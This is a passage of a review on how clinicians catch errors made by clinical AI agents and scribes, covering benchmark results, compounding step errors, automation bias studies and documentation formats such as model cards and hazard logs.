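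The models also tended to become more confident in any diagnosis they kept from the first stage to the last, right or wrong. A physician who sees an agent's stated confidence rise as it works should not treat the rise as confirmation of the diagnosis. She would learn more from seeing which alternatives the agent considered and what evidence ruled them out.

### Using tools and drafting orders

The system next passes the man's details to a calculator. His record lists his weight as 154 pounds, but the system enters 154 in a field for kilograms. The calculator returns a clearance of 88, so the dose stays at 20 mg. The physician sees an exact figure from a reliable formula. She can find the error by checking the inputs, or by noticing that 88 is surprisingly high for a man of 78 with a raised creatinine.

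Developers can block some of these mistakes by making the calculator reject a weight without a unit. They can also test how an agent responds when a tool fails. Fan and colleagues recommend fault-injection experiments, in which researchers give the agent failed, missing or contradictory tool results and check whether it detects the problem.

When the system drafts orders, it may describe an action without carrying it out. For example, the note may include "reduce rivaroxaban to 15 mg and repeat kidney tests in two weeks" while the queue contains only the prescription. Liu and colleagues call this an output gap, and it was the main type of action failure for both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6. In the adrenal case, the plan named an urgent cardiology referral that the model never ordered. Failures to act made up 14% to 21% of failed checkpoints in every model, strong or weak. The physician can catch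 an output gap quickly by comparing each action in the plan with the queue.

A medication change also requires the system to stop the old order. If the 20 mg prescription stays active beside the new one, the man could take both and get 35 mg a day. PhysicianBench reveals little about this risk because its agents had tools for creating orders but none for cancelling them. The physician needs to check both the new order and the active medication list as it will be after she signs.

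AI scribes mainly perform the writing step. AHRQ's figure that 70% of scribe notes contain errors is compatible with high accuracy for individual statements. If each note contains 60 statements, and each statement independently has a 98% chance of being right, about 70% of notes will contain at least one error.

Allaf and Ozcan argue in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* (2026) that invented statements also differ in severity. A clinician may waste time looking for an invented citation, but may harm a patient by following an invented treatment protocol. The fair comparison is with human writing, and here the evidence is more favourable to AI. Fan and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians rated summaries by adapted language models as equal to or better than experts' summaries in most cases. However, those were summaries of existing text, and a scribe has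 to work from speech.

### What the physician can see in the final report

The physician usually starts her review with the final report, where some errors are visible. If the system recommends 15 mg twice a day instead of once, she can spot the mistake by reading carefully, provided she knows the drug.

However carefully she reads the report, she will notice that it never mentions naproxen only if she compares it with her own idea of what a review of this drug should cover: kidney function, weight, bleeding, other medicines and follow-up. The closer analysis of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 suggests that this comparison matters a great deal, since both models left things out far more often than they reached a wrong conclusion. Some of the omissions may have mattered more to the graders than they would to a patient.

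Other errors don't show in the report because it is complete and consistent. One example is the clearance of 60, which was calculated from last year's creatinine. The dose follows from the clearance, the clearance follows from the creatinine, and the report covers every item on her list, so she can find the error only by checking the source. Liu and colleagues found that failures in written notes came mostly from errors at earlier steps, so correcting a sentence in the note may not fix the error that caused it. A wrong clearance may also have determined the order and the date of the next test.

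An agent can reach the right conclusion through faulty steps. Fan and colleagues give the example of an agent that reaches an acceptable diagnosis after choosing an unsuitable imaging tool. That patient is not harmed, but the same method may fail on the next one. Fan and colleagues recommend judging an agent by its actions, the sources it retrieved and its intermediate results. An agent's own account of its reasoning is a poor substitute because nobody can verify it.

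A full log would let the physician check those actions, but she may not have time to read it. GPT-5.5 made about 42 tool calls per task. Reading them at five seconds each would take three and a half of the four minutes she has for the patient. A short list of the values the system used, with their dates and links to the originals, would let her spot the old creatinine much faster, but the naproxen would not appear on it if the system never looked at recent prescriptions.

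### How errors accumulate

A long task can fail often even when each step is reliable. If a task has ten steps and each has an independent 98% chance of going right, the chance that all ten go right is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, so nearly one task in five contains an error. The table gives the result for other levels of reliability, and for 27 steps, the average number of tool calls in PhysicianBench.

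| Reliability of each step | All 10 steps right | All 27 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 25% |
| 98% | 82% | 58% |
| 99% | 90% | 76% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% |

A similar calculation makes the 46.3% completion rate less surprising. PhysicianBench tasks have 6.7 checkpoints on average. An agent that passed each one independently 89% of the time would pass all of them in about 46% of tasks.

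The calculation assumes that an error at one step does not change the chance of an error at another. In practice, steps often fail together. Suppose each of the ten steps fails in 2% of patients. If they always fail in the same patients, perhaps those with an outdated medication list, 98% of tasks are free of error. If no two steps fail in the same patient, 80% are. The 82% figure, which assumes independence, is close to the bottom of that range. Errors with a shared cause therefore affect fewer tasks, but each affected task contains multiple errors that are consistent with one another.

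An error in one step can also cause errors in later steps. A calculator may be right 98% of the time when it receives the correct weight and almost never when it receives the wrong one. A developer who tests each step separately with perfect inputs will not measure the effect of wrong inputs. Multiplying the steps' success rates gives the exact chance that every step goes right only if each rate is the chance that a step goes right when all the earlier ones have.

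In repeated runs of PhysicianBench, GPT-5.5's failures were far from independent. If all tasks were equally hard and the runs independent, the model would complete a given task in all three runs about 10% of the time, and at least once about 85% of the time. The measured figures were 28% and 57%. The model completed some tasks reliably and failed about 43% of all tasks in every run. These repeated failures could come from a fixed gap in the model or from a grading rule that requires something the model never writes. A physician who runs the system again and compares the results may find unstable answers, but will miss a mistake that the system makes every time.

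Self-correction can make an agentic system more reliable. If the system finds and repairs half of its errors before the next step, each step becomes 99% reliable and the ten-step task rises from 82% to 90%. But if the same review also introduces errors into 1% of correct steps, per-step reliability falls back to about 98%, which cancels the gain. Qi and colleagues describe agents that evaluate their own results and ask a person for confirmation when confidence drops. Chiu and colleagues' finding suggests a weakness in that design, because an agent that grows more confident in a wrong diagnosis will not request confirmation.

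Looking at more of the record may also help. GPT-5.5 made more tool calls per task than Opus 4.6 (42 versus 25) and contradicted the chart less. In one example, Opus 4.6 stated that a patient was not taking a type of stomach-acid drug, although it was in the record. But Kimi-K2.6 made as many tool calls as GPT-5.5 and completed only 17% of tasks, so the number of calls is a poor sign of quality.

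Some steps matter more than others. If an agent searches twice for the same blood pressure, one search can fail without consequence, but a wrong weight in the rivaroxaban calculation changes the dose. The 82% is the chance that a task has no errors, so the chance that it causes no harm may be considerably higher.

### Where newer models may have changed the rates

Many of these measurements were made on models that developers have since replaced. The planted-detail experiment included GPT-4o, and the oral exam used models from the first half of 2025. *Accessing LLM vulnerability to medical misinformation*, a summary of a 2026 study in The Lancet Digital Health, reports that larger models tended to accept less medical misinformation, with exceptions. The 66% average may therefore be too high for current models, but it isn't safe to assume that an untested newer model is free of the problem.

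Differences between benchmarks can hide or exaggerate progress. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier test of agents in a simulated record system. Most of its 300 tasks required only one action, such as finding a laboratory value or placing an order. A model that does well there may still struggle with PhysicianBench, where it must connect many such actions without omitting any.

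On PhysicianBench, GPT-5.4 completed 27.7% of tasks and GPT-5.5, released a month later, completed 46.3%. GPT-5.5 was still first on Liu and colleagues' leaderboard in June 2026. Models released since then may do better. A commercial product may add checks that the benchmark's deliberately simple software lacked, but it may also face problems that the benchmark left out, such as scanned letters and interruptions.

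A newer version is not always better. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 29.3% of tasks, against 31.7% for Opus 4.6, a difference within the normal variation between runs. Completion rates changed more within specialties. In immunology and infectious disease, the rate fell from 38.9% to 22.2%, while in a group that combined lung medicine with other fields, it rose from 25.9% to 38.9%. Each group contains few tasks, so chance could explain much of these changes. If the changes are real, a hospital that switched versions would see roughly the same overall error rate, but the errors would affect different patients.

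## How clinicians form beliefs about a system by using it

When a hospital switches to a new version of an AI system, clinicians find out where it fails mostly by using it. A physician sees an output, decides whether to check it, sometimes learns whether it was right, and revises her belief about the system. That belief affects which outputs she checks next. In the spironolactone case, a physician who opens the discharge letter and finds that the other hospital stopped the drug will probably open the letter for her next patient too. If she signs the renewal without looking, she learns nothing that day, and if the patient's potassium rises a week later, an emergency physician elsewhere may treat it without telling her.

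### Where the loop breaks

Clinicians often learn the outcome late or never. A patient may recover despite a wrong order, or get worse for unrelated reasons. An agentic system may also make its mistake several steps before the order, so a physician who hears about a bad outcome may blame her own plan or the drug.

Clinicians can notice a system's false alarms more easily than the cases it misses. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on diagnosis, describes the Epic Sepsis Model, a risk score that hundreds of American hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false alarms. A nurse could recognise many of the false alarms at the bedside, but a missed case produced no alert, so nothing on the screen linked the patient's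 sepsis to the model. Sánchez points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time and can't judge a model's accuracy across a population.

Clinicians also choose which outputs to check, which can make a wrong belief look right. Suppose 10 of 100 summaries read oddly, and there are serious errors in five of those 10 and in five of the other 90. A physician checks only the 10 odd summaries, finds five errors and accepts the rest. Every error she knows about was in an odd summary, so she concludes that the well-written ones are safe. Checking more summaries this way will strengthen her belief. If she also checked 20 of the other 90 at random, she would have about a 70% chance of finding at least one error.

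Serious failures may be too rare for one person to learn from. A physician who has carefully checked 40 summaries and found no errors can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 7%. If a failure occurs once in 200 outputs, she has a 61% chance of checking 100 outputs without seeing it, while a colleague may have seen it twice. The two would then hold quite different beliefs about the same system, each consistent with their own experience.

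Without good feedback, a physician may judge an answer by how well it reads. Sánchez considers it plausible that fluent, confident text makes automation bias more likely, but found no study that tested this directly. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* offers some indirect evidence. Physicians put 25 real clinical dilemmas to GPT-4o, o1 and OpenEvidence and rated the answers. Their satisfaction did not correlate with the accuracy or relevance of the literature the answers cited. The researchers did not assess whether the answers were clinically correct, so the result shows only that physicians may be satisfied with answers that cite poor references.

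### Which error boundaries people can learn

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how people learn an AI's error boundary when feedback is immediate. This was earlier, general research on people working with AI, and the participants were online crowd workers. In a game, they decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer, which they could accept or replace by pressing a button that computed the answer. Accepting a correct recommendation earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and using the button earned nothing, so accepting made money on average only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right.

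The researchers set the rule for defects at random, so workers could not judge the objects themselves. To score well, they had to learn when Marvin was wrong, using the feedback the game gave after each choice. On average, they improved with practice. In one worker's game, Marvin was wrong about every small circle. She first learned to override it on small red circles, then lost money on small blue ones, and made most of her mistakes before round 45. A physician could make the same kind of mistake after relying on an outdated drug list. She might start checking letters from that one hospital and realise only later, perhaps after months, that the system misses scanned letters from every hospital.

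Workers scored higher when the error boundary was simple, meaning that Marvin's errors fitted one description, such as red squares, rather than two, such as red squares and small circles. Scores were also generally lower when the objects had more visible features. A patient's record has far more features than a coloured shape. With an agentic system, the relevant ones may include how a laboratory coded a result or which search the system ran, and the physician may not see these.

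The consistency of Marvin's errors also mattered. Workers could learn the boundary when Marvin was wrong about most objects in one group and never outside it. In another condition, Marvin was wrong about 85% of the objects in the group and 15% of the rest. Only about half of the workers made the best choice in a given round, and they hardly improved. The best policy was still to accept Marvin's advice outside the group, but doing so now earned an average of 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16). Some workers may have had trouble finding the pattern, while others may have seen little point in taking the risk.

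It is unclear how far these results apply to clinicians. Bansal and colleagues excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of workers, which probably made learning look easier than it was. Clinicians have medical knowledge that can help them guess why a system fails, but they get much less feedback than those workers did. Later research has done little to settle the question. *Navigating AI Errors* (2026), a human-factors paper, says that little earlier research has compared different patterns of AI error. None of the nine main studies in Sánchez's review followed clinicians over time to see whether they learned a system's error boundary.

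### When an update changes the errors

An update can invalidate what a clinician has learned about a system's error boundary. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) addresses this problem. Bansal and colleagues report that, in related experiments, an update that made the AI more accurate could still worsen the results of people working with it, because the AI now made mistakes in cases where they had learned to trust it.

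In the earlier worked example, the tool was right in 96% of common cases and 66% of unusual ones, and the clinician was right in 80% of each. Suppose an update changes the tool's accuracy to 94% in common cases and 90% in unusual ones.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 90% | 93.2% |
| Clinician accepts it only in common cases | 92.8% | 91.2% |

If she keeps her old habit, she accepts 16 more errors per 1,000 cases and doesn't benefit from the tool's improvement in unusual cases, because she still decides those herself. If she knew about the change, she could accept all the tool's answers and reach 93.2%.

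Bansal and colleagues describe a measure called backward compatibility, the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. They recommend that developers train new versions to avoid errors in cases where users have learned to trust the old one. An update can still do harm despite a high score. In the example, the new version could retain 98% of the old version's correct answers and still make the clinician's results worse. Nobody appears to have tested this effect in a clinic, but the PhysicianBench results for two versions of Claude Opus are weak evidence that an update can shift errors between specialties.

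### What happens after a run of correct suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists first saw what they believed was an AI system perform perfectly. They read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. The researchers had chosen the category that the supposed AI suggested for each mammogram. The suggestions were correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Researchers still cite the study often, though it is now mainly of historical interest.

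| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the very experienced radiologists, who had practised for more than 15 years on average, resisted the AI's wrong suggestions better than their less experienced colleagues. They still got more than half of those cases wrong.

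The first ten cases were misleading because the system's suggestions were correct in all of them. A radiologist who treated them as a fair sample could have ruled out an error rate above about 26%, but the rate in the next 40 cases was 30%. A hospital could mislead its staff in the same way by introducing a system with a few well-chosen demonstrations. However, some radiologists might have followed the later wrong advice even without the ten correct suggestions. The experiment couldn't measure how much those suggestions contributed, because every radiologist saw them.

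The figures also don't show how much accuracy the radiologists lost by using the system, because they never read the mammograms without it. If they would have been right in 60% of cases on their own, correct suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by 15 to 40. Sánchez notes that the system's error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use. Also, no patient's care depended on the readings.

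Two later studies did compare readings with and without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in arteries) in 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On scans where the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as unremarkable without AI, but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times. The groups were too small to show that long experience fully protects readers against false AI findings.

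The other study tested how readers perform when the AI misses a cancer. Ten breast-screening readers from the British National Health Service examined 60 mammograms with and without AI. For cancers the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The readers also looked at the images less often and for less time in these cases, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. They may have taken the absence of a mark as evidence that there was no cancer. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the drop is weak evidence of how many cancers such readers would miss in ordinary screening.

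Clinicians may respond to human advice in much the same way. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was presented as coming from an AI or a human expert. Still, a physician can often ask a colleague how sure they are, and may learn over the years which questions that colleague tends to get wrong.

### What clinicians believe about language models

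Many physicians have taught themselves to use language models. For *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots*, Siden, Kerman and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 American physicians in 2024 who had worked through written cases with GPT-4. Ten described their knowledge of chatbots as self-taught. Some physicians pasted in the whole case, some pasted parts of it or wrote a summary, and others typed short queries as they would into a search engine.

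Physicians' choices about how much of a case to enter often reflected beliefs about what the chatbot could handle. Some thought a whole case might overwhelm it or lead it to focus on irrelevant details, while others expected more input to produce a more complete answer. A physician who always shortens the case never finds out whether the chatbot could have used the rest. One who tried both methods felt that the chatbot had picked up details that the summary glossed over. Nine of the 22 physicians had tried more than one approach, so they could make at least a rough comparison.

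Siden and colleagues then examined 253 cases from two randomised trials and found that no approach was associated with higher scores. The physicians had chosen their own approaches, so those who pasted in everything may have differed from the rest in other ways. The scores also measured the physicians' final answers, which depended on how they used the chatbot's output. Beliefs about how much text GPT-4 could handle may not hold for newer models, but a physician who still shortens every case would have no reason to notice.

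Benchmark scores may not correct such beliefs. Wang, Li and Jiang (2026), in *Do I Trust the AI?*, asked 37 physicians to evaluate language models' analyses of clinical cases and compared the ratings with the models' benchmark performance. They conclude that benchmarks are a limited guide to the qualities physicians value in clinical reasoning. However, the ratings measure perceived ability, and a physician can be wrong about which analysis is better.

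### How clinicians check answers

In interviews for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, American and Dutch physicians said they reread a model's answers, compared them with their own knowledge or gut feeling, asked follow-up questions and looked at the sources. German trainees in general practice usually thought of possible diagnoses first and used the model as a second opinion, according to *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." These are the physicians' own accounts, and they may check less on a busy day than they remember in an interview.

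Each of these checks misses some errors. Gut feeling is least useful on subjects the physician doesn't know well. A model can answer a follow-up question by repeating its mistake with a new justification. Checking sources seems safer because they provide evidence from outside the model.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians in dermatology each answer 16 questions. After each answer, the physicians saw an AI system's answer with its citations, judged whether the sources supported it, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 correct ones with wrong ones.

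The citations were a useful sign of accuracy. The AI's answer was right 92.9% of the time when most of the physicians who rated a question thought at least one source supported it, compared with 65.8% for the other questions. But physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in only 8 of 23 cases where they thought a source supported the AI's wrong answer, compared with 23 of 25 where they saw no support.

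These numbers are small, and the physicians judged the sources themselves, so a physician who already doubted her own answer may have been more inclined to see support for the AI's answer. If the pattern is real, ordinary use would make it hard to unlearn, because a physician who relies on supported answers would be right about 93% of the time, and that experience would encourage her to accept the wrong 7% too.

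To avoid this, she has to read the cited passage closely enough to see whether it supports the specific claim. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) notes that she may have to search a document for the relevant part and may not have time. It tested models that support their claims with word-for-word quotations, which should shorten the search. Claude Haiku 4.5 often misquoted. Claude Opus 5 quoted accurately but did not always include enough context to support the claim fully. A physician who had learned to look for misquotations in the first model would need to look for missing context in the second.

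How much clinicians check a system's output may also depend on the case. In *Understanding AI's Impact on Clinical Decision-Making*, Mehri (2025) studied 14 Ontario clinicians as they worked through simulated visits. In visits for routine urinary infections, AI support reinforced their mental shortcuts. In visits about mental distress, it added to their work by giving them more information to combine. If clinicians check less in routine cases, which make up most of their work, they will also learn less about the system's errors in those cases.

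Yi, Brown and colleagues (2026) surveyed 39 physicians and interviewed others for *Clinical Reasoning in the Age of AI*, and found that AI-written notes only partly matched how physicians reason and often left out how a patient's condition had changed over time. A physician who has treated the patient for years can notice that omission, but a colleague covering for her might think the note is complete.

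### When clinicians lose skill

Clinicians need their own skill to notice a system's errors, and some evidence suggests that using AI may weaken it. Sánchez found only one study that measured this directly. Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors in Poland performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced an AI detection tool. The share in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study had no comparison group, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the fall. It also doesn't show whether the effect lasts or occurs in other kinds of work.

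A clinician who loses skill may also catch fewer of the AI's mistakes. In the worked example, before the update, the clinician would gain nothing by deciding unusual cases herself if her accuracy fell to the tool's 66%, and she might not notice the change. This is a reasonable inference, but the Polish study measured only what doctors found without AI, not whether they had become worse at spotting its errors.

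## What the documents about a system tell clinicians

Documents could save clinicians much of the time it takes to learn a system's errors through use. A hospital that has tested thousands of outputs can describe in a few lines a failure that one physician might see twice a year. Documents can also stop people from using a tool for the wrong purpose. Mingels (2026), in *Understanding Clinicians’ Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, gives the example of INFLUENCE, which estimates the risk that breast cancer will return in patients who have completed curative treatment. One group used it for decisions about initial treatment instead, and the resulting recommendations were inadequate. A clear statement of the tool's purpose could have prevented this if the group had read it.

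### Who writes the documents and for whom

Google researchers proposed the model card in 2019 as a short record of a model. *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels* lists the card's nine sections, which include intended use, training data, test results for different groups of people, and caveats. Developers can describe failures under caveats, but the format is mainly for other developers and tends to be technical.

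Sendak, Gao and colleagues at the Duke Institute for Health Innovation (DIHI) adapted the idea for front-line clinicians in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* (2020). Their one-page Model Facts label covers how and when to use a model's output, and how and when not to. A later version, DIHI's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*, adds fields for the 31 source attributes that United States certification rules began to require in January 2025.

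The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American group of health systems and technology companies, has a longer card that describes a product in a particular clinical use. According to the draft version (CHAI, 2024), the vendor or hospital that developed the product fills in the card, which is used mainly in purchasing and governance. CHAI's *Health AI “Nutrition Label” Advances* (2025) also presents the card as a first step towards simpler procurement. Clinicians can read completed cards in a public registry, but CHAI did not design the card to be read in the few minutes before a visit.

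Software that counts as a medical device comes with instructions for use, in which the manufacturer describes the intended patients and users, how to operate the device, and any warnings or situations in which nobody should use it. These instructions can describe permitted uses in detail but contain little about which permitted cases the software gets wrong.

Developers of general-purpose language models publish system cards, which are often long reports on a new model's abilities and safety tests. A system card may describe particular failures, such as inventing facts or following instructions hidden in a document. But the tests cover the underlying model, not the clinical product, which adds its own prompts, tools and connections to records. A hospital could not learn from a system card, for example, that its chart-summarising agent skips scanned letters.

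Hazard logs deal with failures most directly. England has two clinical safety standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organisations that deploy it, and both require a log. For each hazard, the manufacturer or deploying organisation records possible causes, the effect on patients, the controls that reduce the risk, and ratings of severity and likelihood. The likelihood is usually a category such as "low" or "medium", which may be based on expert judgement instead of a count of errors.

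*Logging the hazard* (2026), a sponsored article in Healthcare Today by a doctor who works for the AI scribe company Heidi, mentions hazards that NHS England has identified in scribes, including inaccurate transcription, invented statements and uneven recognition of accents. A hazard log entry on accents might give a strong regional dialect as the cause, a wrong symptom in the note as the effect, and review by the clinician as the control. But the clinician doing the review may never have seen the log. She may not have device instructions either, because British regulators do not treat scribes that only transcribe, summarise and draft as medical devices.

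| Document | Author | Main readers | Contents | Treatment of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Model developer | Other developers | Purpose, data, test results | Caveats and differences between groups |
| Model Facts label | Developer or hospital team | Front-line clinicians | How and when to use the output | Warnings about unsuitable uses |
| Device instructions for use | Manufacturer | Clinicians and technical staff | Intended use and operation | Warnings and prohibited uses |
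| CHAI card | Vendor or hospital developer | Buyers and governance staff | Uses, data, maintenance, test results | A field for known risks, which authors can fill with general statements |
| System card | Developer of the underlying model | Researchers, policymakers and business customers | Tests of ability and safety | Specific failures of the model, but not of the clinical product |
| Hazard log | Manufacturer and deploying organisation | Clinical safety staff | Hazards, causes, effects and controls | A list of failures, often without measured rates |

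Specialists have also made model card templates for their own fields, such as *AID-RT* for radiotherapy. These can cover problems that a general template leaves out, but their value still depends on what the developer writes in them.

### What a completed card can leave out

CHAI's example of a completed card describes BriefCase-Triage, software from Aidoc that looks for bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. It alerts radiologists to suspicious scans so they can read them sooner. The card precisely defines the product's scope as workflow triage for adults who have had a head CT without contrast dye. Radiologists must still read every scan in full.

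The card is much less informative about errors. In a test on 220 scans, the software missed 4 of 104 haemorrhages (a sensitivity of 96.15%) and wrongly flagged 6 of the 116 scans without a haemorrhage (a specificity of 94.83%). The card does not describe the four missed cases. If they were all small bleeds close to the bone, a radiologist could use that to decide which unflagged scans to read early.

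The main known risk Aidoc lists is that false positives, missed cases and downtime may slow radiologists down. It lists "None" under known biases, although the patients' race was unavailable. Aidoc found no significant differences in accuracy by age, gender or location, but the whole test contained only ten errors, so it could have detected only large differences. Aidoc measures safety by the speed of the alert, which took 33.5 seconds on average, compared with 267.6 seconds for an earlier device. Speed matters in an emergency, but it does not help a radiologist recognise a scan that the software is likely to miss.

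A radiologist also has to combine the averages with the local rate of haemorrhage to work out how many alerts will be false. Nearly half of the test scans showed a haemorrhage, so only about 6% of the alerts were false. At a hospital where 10% of scans show one, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce about 96 correct alerts and 47 false ones per 1,000 scans, so about a third of the alerts would be false. The card lists the share of alerts that are correct as a secondary measure but gives no figure for it.

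CHAI calls this card an illustration that was still under review, and it now appears in the registry as a completed example. The template allows better answers than this card gives, since CHAI's instructions ask for all known risks, unsuitable settings and limitations. But a vendor can fill in every field without naming any failure mode for clinicians to look for.

### What pathologists wanted to know

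In *Hello AI*, an early study of what clinicians want from such documents, Winter and Wilcox (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them an AI system's predictions for prostate cancer. Besides the reasons for each prediction, the pathologists wanted to know the system's known strengths and limitations, what its developers had optimised it to do, and its medical point of view, such as whether it tends to grade cancers as more or less severe. They compared this to what they know about a colleague whose second opinion they seek, including that colleague's standards.

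*Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (Cai, Winter and colleagues, 2021) describes how a Google team found it difficult to provide this information when writing introductory material for a prostate cancer system. Standard accuracy figures did not help pathologists decide when to rely on the system, because the pathologists did not know how often they themselves erred on the same kinds of case. They wanted answers to questions such as "If I think this is grade group 2, how likely am I to be grading it too high?"

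The team compared the system with general pathologists and found that it was particularly good at distinguishing grade group 1, the least severe, from grade group 2. They advised pathologists who were unsure between the two grades to consider the AI's answer carefully if it was grade group 1, because pathologists tended to grade such cancers too high. This advice specifies a situation that pathologists can recognise and what to do in it.

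Cai and colleagues also changed the questions they asked engineers. When they asked what information a model used, one engineer replied "images and metadata". They then asked which inputs a doctor would normally consider but the model did not receive, and learned that it had no information on how the disease had progressed. Asking the same question about the agent in the spironolactone case might have revealed the missing discharge letters.

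The team could not answer some questions at first. For instance, pathologists wanted to know how the system handled crushed tissue, but nobody had labelled the images in a way that let the team measure this. Different engineers knew about different strange errors the model made, such as marking half of a single gland as cancer and the other half as healthy.

### What clinicians thought of three existing formats

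Mingels interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands in 2024. Each participant saw the same prediction model described in a Model Card, a Model Facts label and a completed TRIPOD-AI checklist, which researchers use to report prediction models in journals.

Clinicians mainly wanted to know whether their patient resembled the people in the training data. They asked where the data came from, how many patients the data included, whom the developers had excluded and which groups were rare. One clinician wondered whether a model trained only on patients with stage N1 cancer would work for a patient with N2, meaning more extensive spread to the lymph nodes. This question makes sense for a prediction model, but a language model's training data are too large and often too secret for such a comparison. For most agents, it would be more useful to know which patients the finished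 product was tested on.

The clinicians found the usual accuracy measure, the area under the curve (AUC), hard to apply. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with a condition than to one without it. One clinician pointed out that a model with an AUC of 0.88 may still be unsuitable if it has the wrong balance between missed cases and false alarms. Clinicians preferred to see figures for false positives and false negatives, and wanted to know when a result was good enough to justify a treatment decision. AI experts also wanted documents to show uncertainty, so that clinicians could recognise unusual cases. Participants disagreed on how well a model had to perform.

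Both groups wanted the limitations sections to be specific. AI experts said developers often fill them in vaguely, partly because someone without clinical training cannot judge which limitations matter. They recommended that clinicians and developers define the limitations together. Some experts wanted software to reject cases outside its scope, but clinicians disagreed about this. One observed that some 72-year-olds are healthier than their age suggests and thought a clinician should decide whether a model applies. A document would support that judgement better if it gave the age limit and explained what goes wrong above it, and how often.

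Participants also wanted less technical language and a short summary inside the software, with more detail available on request. They liked the first page of the Model Facts label most and the Model Card least. But the label didn't give the size of the training data, the criteria for including patients or the balance between groups. The TRIPOD-AI example had this information, but some of it was too technical, and some clinicians felt they might as well read the whole research paper. No format was sufficient alone, so participants suggested combining them.

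These preferences are a reasonable starting point for a better document, but they are weak evidence about which format works best. The three examples differed in layout as well as content, and everyone saw them in the same order. The clinicians all worked in specialised hospitals or academic centres. Five had experience with prediction models and only one with chatbots, so the interviews provide little evidence about what users of agents need. Participants also said what they would like to read, which may differ from what would help them catch an error.

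### A failure-mode entry for a chart-summarising agent

Suppose a hospital tests the agent from the spironolactone case on 1,200 consecutive summaries. The hospital could document one of the failures as follows. All the details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The record contains a scanned letter from another hospital that is newer than the last update to the medication list. |
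| Appearance | The summary gives an outdated drug or dose without a warning. Any queued renewals agree with the summary. |
| Frequency and denominator | This error occurred in 54 of the 150 summaries with the trigger (36%), out of 1,200 summaries tested. |
| Consequence | The physician may renew a drug that another team stopped or overlook a new one. Pharmacists judged that 9 of the 54 errors could have caused serious harm. |
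| Check | Open the newest scanned letter and compare its drugs and doses with the summary. This takes about a minute. |
| Software version | 4.2 |
| Date | The hospital ran the test from 3 to 28 August 2026. It will repeat the test after any change to the model or its access to records. |

By contrast, a generic warning such as "AI-generated content may contain errors. Please review before use." is true of every summary, so it gives the physician no reason to check one chart rather than another. Staff who opened the newest letter in all 150 records with the trigger would find all 54 errors, assuming they read the letters correctly, while staff who checked 150 of the 1,200 charts at random would find about seven.

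The denominator matters because the same 54 errors amount to 4.5% of all summaries. A vendor could truthfully report that lower figure, and a physician might then assume that a patient who had just left another hospital had a 95% chance of an accurate drug list. The 36% figure is an estimate from 150 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 44%, and it might be different at a hospital that receives its letters as searchable text.

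A hazard log could describe the same failure but rate its likelihood as "medium" and list clinician review as the control. The entry shows the clinician what that review should consist of. But she may assume that anything missing from the log is safe, so the hospital should also list what it did not test, such as summaries for children. It should put the most harmful failures first so that she does not have to search through dozens of entries.

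### What a document about an agent has to add

A document about a predictive model can list its inputs, output and accuracy. According to Fan and colleagues, agents also need limits on their actions, traceable evidence, ways to recover from errors and human oversight. A document about an agent should therefore also cover its permitted actions, data access, stopping conditions and logs.

In the rivaroxaban case, the list of permitted actions might allow the agent to queue a new prescription but not to sign it or cancel the old one. A physician who had read the list would know that she has to stop the 20 mg dose herself. The list should also separate actions that need approval from those that take effect immediately, such as sending a message to a patient.

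The description of data access should list the sources the agent can read and those it can't, such as scanned letters. It should also state any limit on the length of search results.

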